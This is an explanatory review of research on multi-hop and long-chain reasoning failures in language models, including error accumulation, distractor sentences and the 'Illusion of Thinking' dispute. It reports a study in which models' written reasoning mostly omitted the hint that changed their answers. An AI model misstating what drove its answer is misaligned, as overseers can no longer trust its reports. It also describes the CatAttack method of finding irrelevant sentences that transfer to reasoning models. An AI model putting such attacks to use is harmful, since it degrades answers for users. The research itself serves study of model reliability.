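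In this example, the result falls toward that of the weaker position but, at 21.5%, is still nearly three points above it. Some drop below the average would occur even without a special effect. If the model found each document independently, with a chance that depended only on the document's position, the expected result would be about 23.6%.

To test whether the models missed the relevant documents or failed to combine them, the researchers told the models which two to use. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 percentage points when the documents were in the last group, and it removed much of the difference in accuracy between positions. The models could often combine the evidence once they had found it. But the instruction also narrowed the search from 18 documents to two, which may have made combining them easier, so the gain is an upper estimate of the errors caused by overlooked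 documents.

Reasoning at length largely solved the problem. With its reasoning mode on, the small open model Qwen3-8B matched the baseline in which a model receives only the two relevant documents. It was also less easily misled by instructions that pointed to the wrong documents.

### A proposed limit on a single pass

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, argue that information theory limits what a model can do in a single pass. By this they mean one call to the model, including any reasoning it writes, with the supplied text as the only source of facts. Their bound compares the uncertainty about the answer, β, with the most information that the output can carry, C, both in bits. If all the possible answers are about equally likely, then

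accuracy ≤ min(1, (C + 1) / β)

A model with a capacity of 200 bits could answer perfectly if the task demanded no more than 201 bits, but its accuracy could not exceed about 50% if the task demanded 400. Wan and colleagues also assume that the demand grows with the length of the text, and that each additional hop multiplies this growth. Accuracy should then drop sharply beyond a certain number of hops. They report that the accuracy of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, followed this pattern.

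The inequality is sound, but it probably doesn't explain why models fail such questions. It concerns how much information a reply must carry, while the difficulty in these tasks is mostly in working out the answer. Choosing one of a million towns takes only about 20 bits, which a few tokens can carry. β is defined as the uncertainty that remains once the question and the text are given, so if the text settles the answer, β is zero and the bound allows perfect accuracy for any number of hops. The steep growth with each hop is a separate assumption, so results that match the curves support that assumption rather than the theorem.

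Wan and colleagues propose a remedy, InfoQA, that does not depend on the bound. It splits a question into single hops and calls the model separately for each. After each call, it writes the result into the question and discards the reasoning that led to it. For the *Titanic* question, the question in the last call would be where James Cameron was born. InfoQA consistently outperformed methods that used one call, though a wrong name from an early call would still carry over into the later ones.

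## Why do written-out reasoning steps still lead to wrong answers?

In the *Titanic* question, writing down "James Cameron" makes the next step easier, but if the model wrote down a wrong name, it would use that in the next step too. A long chain of thought therefore needs very high accuracy at every step to reach the right answer reliably.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the answer. If errors are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and its chance of completing 100 is about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, reverse the calculation to find how many steps a model can manage:

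H = ln(s) / ln(p)

H is the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s, and p is the accuracy per step.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 50 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 99% | 6,932 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, although the difference would barely show on a test of single steps.

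This calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant, that one error does not make another more likely, and that the model never corrects itself. Wan and colleagues drop the first two assumptions by multiplying together each step's chance of being right, given that all earlier steps were right. The product is the chance of an error-free chain, which can be lower than the chance of a correct answer because some chains recover from errors.

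The error rate per step can rise as a chain of reasoning gets longer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave twelve models puzzles that require a sequence of operations to rearrange items into a target order. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 operations, 34% of those that needed 30 and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. If its error rate per operation had stayed the same as in the 10-operation puzzles, it would have solved 47% of those that needed 30 and 29% of those that needed 50.

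Guo and colleagues argue that attention spreads more thinly as the text gets longer, so the model retrieves the current state less reliably. But the change in attention they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that their formula requires. The models also had to find the operations themselves, so the longer puzzles may simply have been harder to plan.

### A few kinds of error dominate

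Errors in long reasoning chains are often of the same kind. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, tested four small open models on seven tasks that they could lengthen without making any single step harder. One was a parity task with up to 50 actions. A typical parity problem lists who flips a coin and who leaves it alone, and the model has to work out which side ends up on top.

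On tasks with 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. The models mostly lost their place in the list rather than misunderstanding what a flip does. As the tasks got longer, the one or two most common kinds of error became more frequent, while the rest changed little.

Inside the models, the right and wrong continuations competed, and some attention heads strengthened the wrong one. Switching off a single head often restored the right one. Li and colleagues built a program that predicts when to intervene and which head to switch off. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small open models, by 6.8 percentage points. When the researchers supplied the exact location of every error, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. Many of the errors were therefore reversible, but a working system would not have their locations in advance.

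### How one error leads to another

A model may justify a wrong answer because it has already written that answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this in the then-current versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, using yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, before any working, and then justified its choice. For example, it wrote that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685, and 9677 is prime.

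When researchers asked the models about their own false claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false and ChatGPT recognised 67%. The models had made these claims to support an answer they had already given. GPT-4 answered only 17% of the questions correctly, but every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a habit of starting with the opposite answer could explain much of the low score.

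Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the two models write out their reasoning before answering. They then made no errors on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. Reasoning models now reason before answering by default. But Zhang and colleagues also found that a mistake in the reasoning could still lead to further mistakes.

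Sinha and colleagues measured this effect. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. The models were open, had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning.

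To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong. Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history grew, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This probably happens because a model trained to continue text in a way consistent with what came before will follow a history full of errors with more errors.

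Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, stayed almost perfect over 100 turns when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them worse. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One reason may be that their software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and they do not refer back to their old answers. Deleting the history also helped models without reasoning.

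Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in a single reply. Without reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. Addition is a favourable case, though, because a model can add several groups of numbers separately and combine the results.

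Early errors also do lasting damage in agents, which use tools over many steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents notice an error and recover.

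*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over many turns, found a similar pattern. Problems with remembering or updating earlier results caused 52% of GPT-5.4's failures. Across the tested models, the most common type of these problems was a turn in which the model worked correctly but started from an earlier wrong result.

### Can models correct themselves?

Models sometimes correct their own errors within a chain of reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) extracted every solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed while reasoning about puzzles. On moderately hard puzzles, the model usually proposed wrong solutions first and reached the right one later. A calculation that treats every error as final would count these successes as failures.

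Asking a model to check its finished answer is less dependable when the model has no new information to check it against. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, reports that such self-correction does not reliably improve accuracy and can reduce it. In a 2025 comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 had 66% accuracy and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model had 94% accuracy and corrected only 16.7%. A strong model's errors may be harder to correct because it already avoids the easier ones.

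If an outside program checks each step and the model can try again, a 1% error rate leads to about one extra attempt every hundred steps instead of ruining the whole chain.

### Missed hops and extra hops

Even a short chain of reasoning can go wrong when a question requires combining facts from several documents. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,080 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller open models that imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, comparing the hops in each chain with the hops the question required. The table illustrates the paper's main categories with invented examples based on the question "Where was the director of *Titanic* born?"

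| Fault | What the model might do |
|---|---|
| Missed hop | Identify James Cameron and stop |
| Wrong hop | Identify Cameron, then give the birthplace of someone else |
| Early extra hop | Look up where the film's lead actor was born before identifying the director |
| Trailing extra hop | Find Kapuskasing, then go on to the history of the town |
| Incomplete coverage | Never use the document that gives Cameron's birthplace |

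Extra hops were the most persistent fault across models and datasets. They did more harm when they came early than when they came after the required hops, probably because later steps built on them. Models rarely reached a correct answer when they missed a hop.

The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, produced a fully correct reasoning chain on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. This drop is steeper than it would be if every hop carried the same independent risk of error, which would give 39% at three hops and 28% at four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much steadier up to three hops, but at four hops 45% of its chains contained early extra steps. The four-hop percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so they probably come from only 11 questions per model.

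Yadav and colleagues also marked answers for "overthinking", meaning unnecessary detail or repeated checks of the same fact. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three question sets, the rate ranged from 36.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 61.7% for a small open Qwen model. Many wrong answers contained overthinking. The researchers conclude that it causes errors, but a hard question could cause both the overthinking and the wrong answer.

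### Irrelevant sentences

A model may also include an irrelevant detail in its calculation. Suppose Tom picks 40 apples on Friday and 30 on Saturday, and five of Saturday's apples are smaller than average. The total is 70, but a model may subtract the five small apples and answer 65.

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, took school mathematics problems and added details that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Accuracy fell in all the models tested, by up to 65%. Nearly every number in an ordinary school problem matters, so a model can learn to use every number it is given.

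CatAttack, a 2025 study by Rajeev and colleagues, showed that an added sentence can cause wrong answers even if it has nothing to do with the problem. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The researchers found such sentences by attacking DeepSeek-V3, then used them successfully on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Doubling a low error rate, for example from 1% to 2%, still leaves most answers correct.

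Longer input can reduce accuracy even when none of it is misleading. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Du and colleagues that found this effect with added blank space. Length may matter in long documents, but it is unlikely to explain the effect of one short sentence about cats.

Current models still make the opposite mistake of overlooking a detail that matters. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that are easy for people. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise.

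### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can help a model find an answer, but it can also lead the model to abandon a correct one. On the easiest puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues used, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used far fewer tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the right solution early, then went on to explore wrong ones.

A chain of reasoning can also get stuck in a loop. In a case from *Circular Reasoning* (2026), an open model with 32 billion parameters had to move a stack of 18 disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with a fixed number of moves for each disk. Those numbers add up to 6,764 moves, but the puzzle needs at least 262,143. The model wrote, correctly, that the problem might be impossible, but then repeated the sentence "so maybe I'm missing a key insight" over and over.

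Long reasoning chains and wrong answers often occur together because hard questions produce both. A fairer way to test whether length causes errors is to vary the amount of reasoning on the same questions. When Guo and colleagues encouraged models to reason for longer, accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points. This suggests that longer reasoning helped little on their puzzles, with no sign that it did harm.

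More reasoning helps many current models. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered four versions of a question correctly, four times each. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at maximum effort. But Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting. In 2% of its attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 produced such long reasoning that it reached its output limit before giving an answer.

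### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once problems become complex enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually larger.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with a few disks but failed almost completely from about eight or nine. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Near that number of disks, they also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left.

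In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) correctly objected that some of the puzzles given to the models were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. If the boat holds three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the River Crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. With a boat that holds four people, the model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, which leaves few valid solutions. But unsolvable puzzles do not explain all of Apple's River Crossing results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves,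 and typically made its first mistake by the fourth move.

Lawsen's other main objection was that a full list of moves can exceed a model's output limit. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. Its last column shows the chance of an error-free solution for an imaginary model that gets each move right 99.73% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no error |
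|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.01% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | under 0.01% |

The limit of about 64,000 tokens in Apple's tests ruled out a full list of moves for 13 disks or more, but not for eight or nine. In a corrected version of the reply, Lawsen accepts this and argues instead that models stop before they reach the limit. One model, for example, stopped "to avoid making this too long".

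Lawsen also asked models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Nearly all of the few attempts succeeded, so the models could state the method. But the program is a standard exercise with many published solutions, and writing it does not require tracking thousands of moves.

In later Tower of Hanoi tests, models still failed when output limits could not explain the failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still had trouble at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models enough tokens for up to eight disks and concluded that the token limit was not the main cause. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplied a simple rule for each move and relabelled the disks so that a memorised solution would not work, but accuracy still collapsed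 as the number of moves grew.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models had the right plan but failed to carry it out. The last column of the table supports this, because it shows that a small, constant error rate per move can produce what looks like a sudden collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the hypothetical model's success rate falls from 71% to 6% with three extra disks.

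A constant error rate cannot explain all of the failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. It failed much earlier in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare in the training text. The tests showed weaknesses in 2025 models but did not establish a fixed limit on reasoning.

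### Written reasoning and the real cause of an answer

A chain of thought is not always an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Training for reasoning often rewards only the final answer, so nothing forces the written steps to match the computation inside the network. The network can also carry out some reasoning steps without writing them down, as when it answers a multi-hop question immediately.

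In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the written reasoning gave other reasons for the new answer.

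Written steps can still be useful despite the experiment's result. When a task needs more steps than the network can perform at once, the model has to rely on what it writes, as the results on adding long lists of numbers suggest. By contrast, the model can use a hint without any written working.

A correct chain can also end in a wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made an error in a simple text task, such as reversing a string. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Most of the 132 errors came from the smallest models. Models can also reach a correct answer through a flawed chain. In the study by Yadav and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 answered MuSiQue questions correctly much more often than it produced a fully correct chain.

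### How reliable current models are

Models can now do advanced work that requires long reasoning. In 2026, AI models proved major open theorems, and Kelly and colleagues cite results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Such proofs have many steps, but a proof checker can verify each one, so errors need not accumulate unnoticed.

Without a checker, the same models still make occasional mistakes on easy questions. Humanity's First Exam contains four versions of each of 136 problems, for a total of 544 questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote them to be easy for people but kept only problems that some model had got wrong. In November 2026, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. People make mistakes on these questions too, and one person working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right.

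The stricter test requires a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly, four times each. The five best models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy was 97.8%, so if its errors were independent, it would get all 16 attempts right on only about 70% of questions. It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Asking such a model the same question again will seldom reveal a mistake.

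Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction in a picture, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Extra reasoning helped much less with vision tasks than with mathematics and symbol tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematics and symbol tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision. If a model misreads a picture, reasoning carefully from the wrong details will not correct the answer.

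Small changes to a question can still greatly affect how often models answer it incorrectly. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that version, but only 11 in 324 attempts at the other three versions combined.
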